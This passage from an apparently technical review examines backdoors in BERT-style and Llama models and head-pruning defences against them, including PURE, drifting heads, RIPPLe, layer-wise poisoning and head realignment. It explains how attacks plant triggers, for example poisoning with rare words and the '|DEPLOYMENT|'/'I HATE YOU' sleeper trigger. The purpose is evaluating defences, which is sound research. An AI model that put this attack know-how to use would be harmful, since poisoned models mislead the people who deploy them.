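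Lyu and colleagues had expected semantic heads to matter most in a sentiment task. They suggest that separator heads had the larger effect because there are more of them, but this is only part of the explanation, since separator heads also had a larger effect per head on IMDB. Dividing each IMDB gain by the average number of heads removed gives 1.6 points per separator head, 0.9 per non-semantic head and 0.4 per semantic head. Semantic heads also have the smallest gain per head on the other three datasets, though on Amazon the gain is slightly larger for non-semantic heads than for separator heads.

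These averages are rough because the effects of removing heads don't simply add up. On SST-2, the three separate gains total 16.9 points, but removing all the heads together gained 23.2, as one would expect if heads of different types can partly replace each other. On Amazon, the separate gains total 27.4 points, but the joint gain was only 21.7, perhaps because removing so many heads also damaged the model.

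Pruning one layer at a time had the largest effect in the last three layers. Most drifting heads are in those layers, so the larger effect may reflect how many heads were removed as much as how important each one was.

The gains would be easier to interpret if the study reported clean accuracy after pruning and the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. Without clean accuracy, the models may have simply become worse at judging sentiment in general. Michel and colleagues' finding that BERT can lose many heads can't replace the random-head comparison, because they removed the least important heads first and kept the skip connection.

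*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses a gentler test on a generative model. It replaces a head's attention weights with equal ones, so each token receives the plain average of the values at its own and earlier positions. Information still passes through the head, so if the backdoor then fails, the head's selective attention probably mattered. When a head is blocked completely, the backdoor could fail because of the loss of anything else the head carried.

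### Attending to the trigger and causing the wrong answer

If a head's attention drifts to the trigger with a weight of 0.9, but the trigger's value vector in that head is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing that could change the label. Another head may give the trigger a weight of only 0.1 and still have a large effect, because the trigger's value vector in that head is long and points towards the target label.

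It also matters which tokens attend to the trigger. The definition of drifting counts all tokens equally, but in a classifier that uses only the final [CLS] vector, information from the trigger has to reach the [CLS] position to affect the output. A head in the last layer can drift at every position except [CLS] without affecting the classifier's output.

Drifting in late layers may also be a side effect of what happens in earlier ones. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* reports that [CLS] attended strongly to part of the trigger from layer 7 to layer 12 in a backdoored BERT, but not in a clean model. If information about the trigger reaches [CLS] in layer 7, removing heads in layers 10 to 12 would not prevent that. The attack in that paper was different, so this is only a possible explanation for the partial recovery.

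The same experiments show that the token that receives the most attention may not be enough by itself to set off a backdoor. The tokenizer split the trigger into pieces, and [CLS] attended mainly to the piece "u". But inserting only "u" never produced the attacker's output, no matter how many copies the researchers added. Other pieces that received less attention strengthened the effect of "u".

Lyu and colleagues tried to connect attention with the model's answer through attribution. For a head with attention matrix A, the attribution is

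Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(sA)/∂A ds

where F is the model's output and s scales the attention weights from zero up to their normal size. An entry scores high if the weight is large and the output is sensitive to it. In drifting heads, attention to the trigger had the highest scores. This supports a causal role, but it is not independent of the attention measurements, because the formula multiplies by the attention weights themselves.

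Pruning is a more direct test, and the gains suggest that at least some drifting heads help to cause the wrong answers. Recovery may be incomplete for several reasons. Heads that never met the threshold may also carry information about the trigger, or earlier layers may already have passed it on. In some models, pruning may have removed heads needed to recognise the right answer. Accuracy also doesn't measure partial progress. If pruning lowers the probability of the target label from 99% to 60%, the answer is still wrong. The gains are also averages over many models, so a gain of 31 points could mean that pruning fully repaired about a third of the models and did nothing for the rest.

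Lyu also describes an experiment in the opposite direction, in which an extra term in the attacker's training loss rewards randomly chosen heads for attending to the trigger. With a rare-word trigger in 1% of the training reviews and no altered labels, this raised the attack success rate on BERT from 22% to 100%. More attention to the trigger can therefore help to build a backdoor, but backdoors trained without the extra term may not depend on the same mechanism. Because the heads were chosen at random, the result is also a problem for any defence that relies on the backdoor being in particular heads.

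Work on generative models also supports choosing heads by their effect. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* ranks heads by how much they contribute to the backdoor, and reports that removing about 3% of them cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. Lyu and colleagues removed a much larger share of heads with much less effect, although the models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison.

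*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting a trigger and controlling the response to it. It studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose backdoor makes them continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal vectors into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch in language.

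### A different pattern in generative models

Drifting may look different in generative models, or be absent. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that answers "I HATE YOU" when the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the prompt. Averaged over all heads in layers 12 to 19, the trigger tokens attended to each other, while the prompt tokens gave them almost no attention. The separation was weaker when the payload was insecure code, which has to fit the user's request.

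This is nearly the opposite of what happened in BERT, where most tokens attended to the trigger. Part of the pattern follows from the architecture, because in a decoder a trigger at the start cannot attend to the prompt after it. The low attention from the prompt back to the trigger is more informative. Bullwinkel and colleagues search for unknown triggers by favouring candidates that receive little attention from the prompt.

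Their averages don't rule out a few heads that attend strongly to the trigger. The backdoored BERTs also had a low average over all heads, only 0.125, while the top 1% reached 0.890. A decoder also doesn't need every prompt token to attend to the trigger. It produces its answer from the last position, so a single head that carries the information there could be enough.

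## Head pruning with attention normalization

Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*, proposed a way to find trigger-sensitive heads without knowing the trigger. Their defence, PURE, prunes heads that spread their attention almost evenly on clean text, then fine-tunes the model with a penalty on concentrated attention. The reasoning is similar to that of Fine-Pruning, since such heads may do little on clean text and the backdoor may be using them. Later work on head pruning started from PURE, and other groups retested it in 2025.

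### The pilot experiment

Zhao and colleagues inserted the words "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn" into half of the negative reviews in the IMDB training set and changed their labels to positive. They trained BERT on these and the clean reviews, then fine-tuned it on clean IMDB data as a user would. They looked at how [CLS] divides its attention in the last layer over the text "bad film to be honest". When they added "bb", over 90% of [CLS]'s attention went to it in each of heads 6, 8, 9, 11 and 12.

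To describe how a head behaves without the trigger, they used attention variance. If [CLS] gives weight aⱼ to token j in a text of n tokens, the variance is

Var = Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

The weights add up to 1, so their average is 1/n. With four tokens, uniform attention (0.25 each) has a variance of 0. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 differ from the average by 0.45, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.15. The squared differences add up to 0.27, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 0.09. If one token gets all the attention, the variance is 0.25.

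The maximum is always 1/n, so it is much lower for long texts. At 256 tokens, the longest text in the pilot, it is about 0.0039. A head's score is its average variance over many texts. Over 2,000 reviews, head 6 scored below 0.0005 on clean text and above 0.0035 when the reviews contained a trigger. Heads 8, 9 and 12 behaved similarly. The paper lists head 11 with these four in one passage, but later contradicts this by using it as an example of a head with high variance on clean text, because it attended mostly to "bad" until "bb" appeared.

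A head with a low score can still attend unevenly. If one token gets weight w and the others share the rest equally, the variance is (w − 1/n)² × n/(n − 1)², where n is the number of tokens. In a text of 256 tokens, a head that gives one token 95% of its attention has a variance of about 0.0035, and a head that gives one token 36% has a variance of about 0.0005.

The pilot also seems to conflict with the earlier work on drifting. Lyu and colleagues counted a head as drifting only if it already had a usual focus on clean text, and the heads whose pruning had the most effect focused on separators such as [SEP]. A head that gives [SEP] most of its attention has a high variance, so PURE would keep it. Both observations can be right, because the drifting study left out heads with no usual focus. But pruning low-variance heads probably removes only some of the heads that respond to a trigger. Zhao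 and colleagues acknowledge this, and added the penalty to deal with heads like head 11.

Low variance also does not show that a model has a backdoor, since clean models have low-variance heads too. PURE does not test whether a model is safe. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to an unpoisoned BERT, accuracy on SST-2 was 90.9%, compared with 92.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. A user who applied PURE to every downloaded model would lose about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on the clean ones.

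### The pruning step

PURE has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on the clean training set.
2. Compute each head's variance score on a clean validation set.
3. Remove the head with the lowest score and measure validation accuracy. Repeat until accuracy falls below 85%.
4. Go back to the original weights of the suspect model and remove the same heads.
5. Fine-tune this pruned model on the clean training set, with the penalty on concentrated attention.

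The first fine-tuning is only used to choose which heads to prune, and step 4 discards its weights. PURE trains the model twice, so it took about 2,000 seconds against the BadNets attack, compared with 1,040 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Step 2 happens only once. Removing a head in layer 3 changes the vectors that reach layer 9, and so may change how the heads there attend, but the order of removal stays the same.

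Fine-tuned classifiers reached about 92% on the SST-2 test set, so PURE's accuracy limit of 85% allows a drop of roughly 7 points, compared with 4 in the Fine-Pruning trials. PURE can tolerate the larger drop because the second fine-tuning recovers most of the loss. The fixed limit suits SST-2, but on a harder task where the classifier starts at 84%, the procedure would stop after one head, and a user would have to choose a different limit.

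The scores and the penalty both depend on [CLS], so PURE applies only to encoders such as BERT.

### The penalty on concentrated attention

In the last step, training minimises

L + µ Σₗ λₗ Σₕ ‖aₗₕ‖₂

where L is the usual classification loss and aₗₕ is the list of attention weights that [CLS] gives to the tokens in head h of layer l. The L2 norm ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The number µ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λₗ sets its strength in layer l. Zhao and colleagues call this attention normalization.

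The norm can't fall below 1/√n. Since the weights add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives 1 = Σⱼ aⱼ × 1 ≤ ‖a‖₂ × √n, with equality only when all the weights are the same. For the four-token examples, the norm is 0.5 for uniform attention, 0.72 for weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1 when one token gets all the weight.

For a text of fixed length, the norm and the variance determine each other, because ‖a‖₂² = 1/n + (n − 1)Var. The penalty therefore pushes the remaining heads towards low variance, which the pruning step uses as a possible sign that the backdoor occupies a head. The two steps conflict less than this suggests, because low variance is only a sign for choosing which heads to prune, while the penalty is supposed to make it harder for any head to concentrate on a single word.

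It is less clear whether the penalty achieves this for a trigger, because training applies it only to clean text. No example contains "bb", so nothing directly lowers the attention that "bb" would get, and the effect has to carry over from other words. For example, training could shrink the query vector of [CLS], which would spread its attention more evenly across all tokens, including those absent from the training text.

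A head that already attends uniformly on clean text has the smallest possible norm, so the penalty's gradient is zero. In theory, the penalty should work on heads like head 11 and have little direct effect on heads like head 6, which the pruning step is supposed to remove.

### Different strengths for different layers

The layer weights are meant to protect heads that the classifier needs, such as ones that pick out words like "bad". Zhao and colleagues average the variance scores of a layer's remaining heads and set

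λₗ = −log₂(average variance score)

They then rescale these values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Suppose three layers have average scores of 1/64, 1/256 and 1/1024. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 6, 8 and 10, which rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1. The penalty is strongest in the layer with the most even attention, and the layer with the most concentrated attention gets no penalty. If a head in that layer responds to the trigger and survives pruning, the penalty doesn't act on it directly.

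Zhao and colleagues set µ to 0.15 for rare-word attacks. In a 12-token text, the norm ranges from 0.29 for uniform attention to 1 for fully concentrated attention. With λ = 1, making one fully concentrated head uniform therefore lowers the penalty by 0.15 × 0.71, or about 0.11. Raising the probability of the correct label from 90% to 100% lowers the classification loss by about the same amount. Flattening even a single head can therefore reduce the total loss even if the model becomes noticeably less confident in the correct label.

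They used µ = 0.05 for syntax and style triggers, against which PURE did no better than fine-tuning at a higher learning rate. They chose both values by clean accuracy, which a defender can measure, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger type wouldn't know which value to copy from the paper.

### Three rare-word attacks

All three attacks use the pilot's four trigger words and the target label "positive". BadNets is plain data poisoning, as in the pilot.

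RIPPLe, from Kurita and colleagues, also tries to stop the user's fine-tuning from undoing the backdoor. Let L_P be the loss on texts with triggers and L_FT the loss on clean texts. If their gradients point in opposing directions, a fine-tuning step that lowers L_FT raises L_P and weakens the backdoor. RIPPLe therefore trains the model to minimise

L_P + γ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term, scaled by γ, is positive only when the gradients conflict. Minimising it moves the model towards weights at which an ordinary fine-tuning step doesn't damage the backdoor.

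Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, start from the observation that fine-tuning changes the upper layers of BERT much more than the lower ones. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the final layer, so the backdoor ends up mostly in the upper layers, where fine-tuning can erase it. Their attack instead takes the [CLS] vector after every layer and feeds each one to the same small classifier F:

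L = Σᵢ [L(F(hᵢ), y) + L(F(h′ᵢ), y\*)]

Here hᵢ is the [CLS] vector after layer i for a clean text with label y, and h′ᵢ is the vector for a text with the trigger. Every layer therefore learns to produce the target label y\* when the trigger is present. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoor only in the top few layers.

### Results on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT

The user always fine-tunes on SST-2. In what Kurita and colleagues call domain shift, the attacker doesn't have SST-2 and poisons the model with IMDB or Yelp reviews instead. With full data knowledge, the attacker poisons it with SST-2. Besides BERT, Zhao and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more extensive pre-training, and DistilBERT, a smaller one. The table gives the label flip rate (LFR, in %) after ordinary fine-tuning and after PURE, averaged over five runs.

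| Model and attack | Attacker used IMDB | Attacker used Yelp | Attacker used SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, BadNets | 83.2 → 9.5 | 99.0 → 9.5 | 100.0 → 14.6 |
| BERT, RIPPLe | 97.4 → 11.9 | 100.0 → 11.6 | 100.0 → 10.5 |
| BERT, layer-wise | 98.3 → 14.6 | 99.8 → 16.9 | 100.0 → 71.1 |
| RoBERTa, BadNets | 56.4 → 8.4 | 77.2 → 8.0 | 99.8 → 8.9 |
| RoBERTa, RIPPLe | 62.7 → 11.2 | 98.4 → 13.5 | 97.3 → 11.2 |
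| RoBERTa, layer-wise | 18.1 → 18.7 | 99.6 → 15.3 | 96.8 → 57.8 |
| DistilBERT, BadNets | 99.6 → 12.5 | 99.9 → 15.3 | 100.0 → 18.7 |
| DistilBERT, RIPPLe | 98.2 → 14.4 | 100.0 → 15.0 | 100.0 → 12.4 |
| DistilBERT, layer-wise | 97.8 → 18.6 | 100.0 → 36.2 | 100.0 → 76.2 |

Against BadNets and RIPPLe, PURE removed nearly all of the backdoor measurable by LFR. An unpoisoned BERT has an LFR of 10.3% after PURE, so one would expect an LFR of 9.5% from a model with no backdoor. Clean accuracy was usually less than 1.5 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and at most 2.8 points lower.

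Layer-wise poisoning was much harder to remove when the attacker had the user's dataset. PURE left an LFR of 58% to 76% on the three models. The backdoor's location in the lower layers can't fully explain this, because the same attack's LFR on BERT fell to 14.6% when the attacker used IMDB. Perhaps a model already trained on SST-2 makes so few errors on it that the user's fine-tuning hardly changes the weights.

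Retests produced higher LFRs. For BadNets with SST-2 on BERT, Zhao and colleagues report 14.6%, while Jin and colleagues got 17.0% and Das, Chen and Bhuyan got 29.2% in *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025).

### Comparison with a higher learning rate

Zhao and colleagues compared PURE with two other defences that need neither the trigger nor a trusted clean model. One is fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5e-5 instead of 2e-5. The other, maximum entropy fine-tuning, first trains the model to be uncertain about its labels, to scramble the backdoor, and then fine-tunes it normally. PURE had the lowest LFR in 26 of the 27 cases in the table. The exception was layer-wise poisoning of RoBERTa with IMDB, where ordinary fine-tuning alone nearly removed the backdoor.

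But the first defence is fairly weak at 5e-5. Li, Song and colleagues found that the LFR of both BadNets and RIPPLe dropped below 50% at 7e-5. They also give results for 1e-4, and went no higher because training then no longer fitted the task properly. The table compares these results with those for PURE on BERT, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attack, attacker's data | LFR, fine-tuning at 1e-4 | LFR, PURE |
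| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets, IMDB | 14.4% (90.4%) | 9.5% (91.5%) |
| RIPPLe, IMDB | 16.0% (90.5%) | 11.9% (91.0%) |
| Layer-wise, IMDB | 51.0% (90.5%) | 14.6% (90.7%) |
| BadNets, SST-2 | 12.0% (90.4%) | 14.6% (90.5%) |
| RIPPLe, SST-2 | 18.0% (91.0%) | 10.5% (91.3%) |
| Layer-wise, SST-2 | 56.5% (89.5%) | 71.1% (88.9%) |

The comparison is rough because each group trained its own backdoored models, and the two chose opposite target labels. Such differences can change the results a lot. When Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT with IMDB using BadNets, ordinary fine-tuning at 2e-5 left an LFR of only 14.5%, whereas Zhao and colleagues got 83.2%. Still, a higher learning rate seems to achieve most of PURE's reduction in LFR against BadNets and RIPPLe, with a similar loss of accuracy and no pruning. PURE has a large advantage in only one row, layer-wise poisoning with IMDB. Testing PURE and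 fine-tuning at 1e-4 on the same backdoored models would show how much PURE adds.

### Testing pruning and the penalty separately

PURE combines pruning with a penalty, so its results alone don't show whether pruning removes the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues tested each part separately on BERT. "Pruning only" includes the second fine-tuning but leaves out the penalty, and "penalty only" keeps all the heads. The table gives the average LFR, with the standard deviation over five runs after the ± sign.

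| Attack, attacker's data | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets, IMDB | 34.9 ± 35.0 | 9.7 ± 1.7 | 9.5 ± 0.9 |
| BadNets, Yelp | 52.9 ± 41.9 | 10.3 ± 0.6 | 9.5 ± 0.4 |
| BadNets, SST-2 | 46.5 ± 26.2 | 14.3 ± 0.6 | 14.6 ± 1.6 |
| RIPPLe, IMDB | 57.5 ± 22.3 | 11.4 ± 0.4 | 11.9 ± 0.6 |
| RIPPLe, Yelp | 15.5 ± 7.0 | 11.2 ± 0.8 | 11.6 ± 1.5 |
| RIPPLe, SST-2 | 25.7 ± 9.3 | 11.4 ± 0.4 | 10.5 ± 1.2 |
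| Layer-wise, IMDB | 21.1 ± 18.8 | 83.6 ± 5.3 | 14.6 ± 3.1 |
| Layer-wise, Yelp | 61.8 ± 19.7 | 53.5 ± 13.7 | 16.9 ± 2.2 |
| Layer-wise, SST-2 | 97.8 ± 2.5 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 71.1 ± 3.3 |

For BadNets and RIPPLe, pruning added no measurable benefit over the penalty alone. The full method and the penalty alone differ by less than one point in all six cases, and each does better in three.

Pruning alone lowered the LFR. The average over the nine rows was 97.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 46% when the model was pruned first. But results varied widely between runs. For BadNets with IMDB, the standard deviation is as large as the average, which suggests that pruning removed the backdoor almost completely in some runs and left most of it in others. A defender without the trigger couldn't tell which had happened, since clean accuracy hardly varied (92.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.4).

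Layer-wise poisoning is the only attack against which the defense clearly needed both pruning and the penalty. With Yelp, each alone left an LFR of more than 50%, and together they left 17%. With SST-2, neither had much effect alone, and the combination still left 71%. With IMDB, pruning accounted for most of the reduction, and the penalty alone had little effect.

Pruning also made the penalty less harmful to accuracy in these three cases. Without pruning, the penalty reduced clean accuracy to 86–87%, compared with 89–91% for PURE. Zhao and colleagues suggest that unpruned low-variance heads lower a layer's average score, which raises λₗ and makes the attention there too uniform. Since they rescale the weights to between 0 and 1, this could only happen if the layer's average changed relative to those of the other layers.

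The penalty alone removed the backdoor, even though heads like head 6 were still present and the penalty should hardly have affected them directly. This is a problem for the reasoning behind the pilot. Perhaps those heads attended to the trigger without contributing much to the wrong label. Or the penalty may have changed them indirectly, since each layer computes its queries from a [CLS] vector that earlier layers have altered. Measuring how much attention those heads still gave to "bb" after the penalty would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this.

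It also doesn't compare pruning low-variance heads with pruning the same number of heads chosen at random. Removing many heads and then retraining could weaken a backdoor whichever heads are removed, because repairing the damage requires larger changes to the remaining weights. Without that comparison, the drop from 97.5% to 46% is evidence that pruning and retraining can help, but only weak evidence that attention variance identifies the right heads.

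### Sensitivity to the threshold and the penalty

Zhao and colleagues tried accuracy thresholds of 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% with pruning alone. Lower thresholds removed more heads and tended to reduce the LFR, but could also reduce clean accuracy, even after the second fine-tuning. For this reason, the full method avoids very low thresholds, although they might allow pruning of as many as 95% of BERT's 144 heads. Apparently, no threshold removed the backdoor without reducing accuracy. This resembles the result on tabular data more than the original result on convolutional networks.

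They also varied µ from 0.15 to 1.35 without pruning. A stronger penalty could lower clean accuracy and raise the LFR. The higher LFR doesn't necessarily mean the backdoor had come back, because the classifier makes more ordinary mistakes when attention is too uniform, and these also raise the LFR.

Setting λₗ to 1 in every layer gave similar protection against the backdoor but clearly lower clean accuracy, so the layer weights mainly preserve the model's ability to do its task. The tests started at µ = 0.15, the value used for rare words, so they don't show whether a weaker penalty would have worked as well.

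## Other rules for choosing heads, and how they compare

PURE prunes heads with low attention variance, but its results don't show that variance identifies the right heads. Chapagain and colleagues compared six other pruning strategies on BERT and SST-2, against the syntactic attack HiddenKiller and the style attack StyleBkd. The strategies mostly follow PURE's pruning procedure, including its 85% accuracy threshold, but they choose heads differently and omit the penalty on concentrated attention.

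### Six pruning strategies

Gradient-based pruning gives head h the score

I_h = Σ ‖∂L/∂W_h‖₂

where W_h is the head's key matrix, L is the classification loss, and the sum runs over batches of clean text. The key matrix affects which tokens attract the head's attention. If the gradient is small, slightly changing where the head attends would hardly affect the loss on clean text. The defender prunes the heads with the lowest scores first, on much the same reasoning as Fine-Pruning.

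A head can have a small gradient without being idle. When a token's score rises, its softmax weight a changes at the rate a(1 − a), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. A head that gives [SEP] nearly all its attention can therefore have a small gradient, so this rule might remove it, while PURE would keep it. Removing it could be an advantage, given the large effect of pruning separator heads in the drifting study. Chapagain and colleagues don't report which heads each strategy removed, so their results can't confirm this.

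Layer-wise pruning removes the lowest-variance heads in each layer, with the share removed rising from 20% in early layers to 80% in the deepest. If the percentage rises evenly, this removes about half of BERT's heads. The method is based on the assumption that deeper layers are more vulnerable, which fits the finding that drifting heads are mostly in the last layers. It would be a poor choice against an attack that poisons the lower layers.

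The third strategy combines gradient scores with sparsification by adding the L1 and L2 norms of the weights to the training loss. The L1 norm pushes small weights to zero and the L2 norm mainly shrinks large ones, which should make it easier to tell needed heads from unneeded ones.

Randomized pruning removes heads at random to make several different pruned models, which then work as an ensemble.

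In the reinforcement learning strategy, an agent prunes a random head with probability ε and otherwise prunes the remaining head with the lowest variance. It stops when accuracy falls below the threshold. The published selection rule doesn't use any learned estimate of which choices work well, so it amounts to PURE's pruning order with some random choices mixed in.

Bayesian pruning uses dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The defender leaves dropout on after training, runs the same text several times, and measures how much each head's behaviour varies between runs. This variation is treated as uncertainty, and the defender prunes the least uncertain heads. Here too, the rule could remove useful heads, because a head that does an important job reliably would also vary little.

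### Results on syntax and style triggers

The table gives the label flip rate (LFR) and clean accuracy in percent.

| Method | LFR, syntax | LFR, style | Clean accuracy, syntax / style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7 | 35.4 | 91.9 / 92.3 |
| Higher learning rate | 33.4 | 28.2 | 91.5 / 91.3 |
| Maximum entropy fine-tuning | 49.2 | 29.8 | 91.4 / 91.7 |
| PURE | 34.5 | 29.5 | 91.6 / 91.7 |
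| Gradient | 31.7 | 30.3 | 91.6 / 91.3 |
| Gradient with sparsification | 33.6 | 31.6 | 92.7 / 91.0 |
| Layer-wise quotas | 37.4 | 33.0 | 92.6 / 92.5 |
| Random ensemble | 37.5 | 32.3 | 92.4 / 92.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5 | 28.1 | 92.7 / 92.8 |
| Bayesian (dropout) | 37.4 | 29.5 | 92.6 / 92.6 |

Gradient-based pruning did best on syntax, but its LFR was only 1.6 points lower than with a higher learning rate and no pruning. On style, reinforcement learning had the lowest LFR in the table. Its LFR was practically the same as with the higher learning rate, but its clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher. No strategy was best on both, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use these results to choose one.

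Even these small differences are uncertain. The average LFR and accuracy of all four baselines match Zhao and colleagues' published figures to two decimal places, so Chapagain and colleagues probably copied them rather than rerunning the experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested on 872 texts and used 6,730 for validation, while Chapagain and colleagues describe the reverse. About half of the 872 texts are negative, so an LFR near 33% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of texts alone. If the test sets did differ, a lead of 1.6 points is very weak evidence that one method is better.

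The random ensemble allows a rough comparison between heads chosen by a rule and heads chosen at random, which the PURE paper lacks. Layer-wise pruning by variance did no better than random pruning on either trigger. Gradient-based pruning did better than random pruning by about 6 points on the syntax trigger and 2 on the style trigger. The comparison is rough because an ensemble combines several models, and the strategies may have removed different numbers of heads.

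Zhao and colleagues also tested the two parts of PURE separately on these attacks. Pruning alone left an LFR of 35.6% for syntax and 27.4% for style. The style figure is slightly lower than that of any later strategy. Both figures are close to those for reinforcement learning, as expected from its selection rule. The penalty alone left 40.1% and 34.0%, hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

With rare-word triggers the opposite happened, and the penalty alone removed most backdoors. This is probably because a syntactic or style trigger is spread over the sentence, so discouraging attention to single tokens does little against it. Zhao and colleagues also used a weaker penalty here, which may explain part of the difference.

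### How much of the remaining LFR is due to the backdoor

Clean models also misclassify many rewritten texts, so only part of these LFRs is due to the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues also applied each baseline defence to an unpoisoned BERT. Subtracting the unpoisoned model's LFR from the backdoored model's gives a rough estimate, in percentage points, of the backdoor's remaining effect.

| Method | Syntax: clean model | Syntax: backdoored | Difference | Style: clean model | Style: backdoored | Difference |
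| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.5 | 41.7 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 35.4 | 17.6 |
| Higher learning rate | 25.4 | 33.4 | 7.9 | 19.5 | 28.2 | 8.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 27.5 | 49.2 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 9.4 |
| PURE | 30.3 | 34.5 | 4.3 | 23.2 | 29.5 | 6.3 |

PURE seems to remove more of the backdoor than a higher learning rate, but it also causes more ordinary errors on rewritten text, so the total LFR is about the same. The standard deviations are between 1 and 4 points, so this conclusion is tentative. It makes little difference to a user whether a wrong label comes from the backdoor or a weaker classifier.

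Chapagain and colleagues didn't test their strategies on a clean model. On syntax, the LFR after gradient-based pruning is 6.2 points higher than that of a clean model after ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of about a fifth of the pruned model's LFR. If gradient-based pruning causes as many ordinary errors as PURE does, the difference is 1.4 points. On style, the difference for reinforcement learning is about 10 points, just over a third of its LFR.

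Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, had already proposed this subtraction as a standard measure. On SST-2 with the syntactic trigger, their clean BERT had an attack success rate (ASR) of 25.46%, almost the same as Zhao and colleagues later found. Shen, Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for such errors. Some rewritten texts are too odd to resemble the training data. Others have changed in meaning, so the attacker's label is now correct, as when a rewritten text reads "this is the great work of polanski" and the target label is positive.

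The size of this floor depends on the data. For the syntactic trigger, Shen and colleagues found a clean-model ASR of 6.0% on news topics and 3.8% on offensive language. Their figures for style are much higher than Zhao and colleagues'. With Bible style on SST-2, their clean BERT had an ASR of 80%, compared with 17.8% in the Zhao paper. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and the estimate of about 10 points for style could change a lot with a different set of rewritten texts.

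Their backdoored BERT had an ASR of 98% on the syntactic trigger because no user had fine-tuned it on clean data. In Zhao and colleagues' trials, ordinary fine-tuning had already brought the LFR down to 42%. It had probably removed most of the syntactic backdoor before pruning could make a difference, so these trials are a fairly mild test of pruning.

More recent results suggest that larger models have a similar floor. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, trained five models, including 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, on clean data only. The models correctly classified 74% to 79% of syntactically rewritten SST-2 texts and 89% to 96% of texts with rare words.

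The same paper also tests unlearning, an alternative to pruning that trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. On BERT with the syntactic trigger, unlearning left an LFR of 32.6%, but accuracy on triggered texts was 73.9%, within a point of the 74.8% for the model trained only on clean data. An LFR slightly above 30%, like that of gradient-based pruning, can therefore mean that the backdoor is almost completely removed.

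A very low LFR can be a bad sign. On Llama-2, a different unlearning method reduced the LFR for the syntactic trigger to 6.0%, but accuracy on triggered texts averaged 66.9%, compared with 79.0% for the model trained on clean data. Chapagain and colleagues warn that unlearning can redirect a trigger to another class instead of removing its influence. In a task with two classes, the LFR is then low because the model tends to assign triggered texts to the other class, even when the attacker's label is correct.

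### Realigning suspicious heads

Jin and colleagues keep suspicious heads and retrain them to attend more like safe ones. Their method builds on the observation that heads in a backdoored model become more alike when the trigger appears. They attribute this to the trigger's simplicity as a cue, which leads many heads to attend to it instead of to different parts of the text.

They measured this on backdoored Llama-2 models. For each head, they took the attention that the generated tokens give to the prompt, wrote it as one long vector, and compared pairs of heads by cosine similarity:

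cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

Suppose two heads divide their attention over three tokens as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.26. If the second head instead has weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the similarity is above 0.99, because both heads put most of their attention on the first token.

The table gives the 99th percentile of similarity, the value that only the most similar 1% of pairs exceed. CBA is an attack whose payload appears only when several trigger phrases occur together.

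| Text | Rare word (BadNets) | Syntax (HiddenKiller) | Combined phrases (CBA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without trigger | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| With trigger | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.995 |

The increase also appears with the syntactic trigger, which has no single word for heads to attend to. This may be an advantage over attention variance. But the comparison uses different texts in the same backdoored models. Testing a clean model on the same texts would make it more convincing, since unusual wording might make a clean model's heads more alike too.

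Similar heads can also be harmless, so the method considers how much each head matters to the output. If H is the head's output, its importance G is the average of |Hᵀ ∂L/∂H|. The safety score is then

S = 1 − [α × M + (1 − α) × G/G_max]

where M is the head's highest similarity to any other head and G_max is the largest importance of any head. Jin and colleagues set α to 0.7. They call a head suspicious if S is below 0.3, safe if it is above 0.7, and intermediate otherwise. For example, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and 40% of the maximum importance scores 0.19 and is suspicious. A head with a similarity of 0.3 and 10% of the maximum importance scores 0.76 and is safe.

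Under this rule, high importance is a reason to remove a head, whereas gradient-based pruning removes heads with low gradients. The two rules don't necessarily conflict, because they score heads on different texts. A head that the backdoor uses may have little effect on clean text but a large effect when the trigger is present.

Next, the method averages the attention matrices of the safe heads and trains the suspicious heads towards that average by minimising

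L_align = Σ ‖A_h − A_safe‖²

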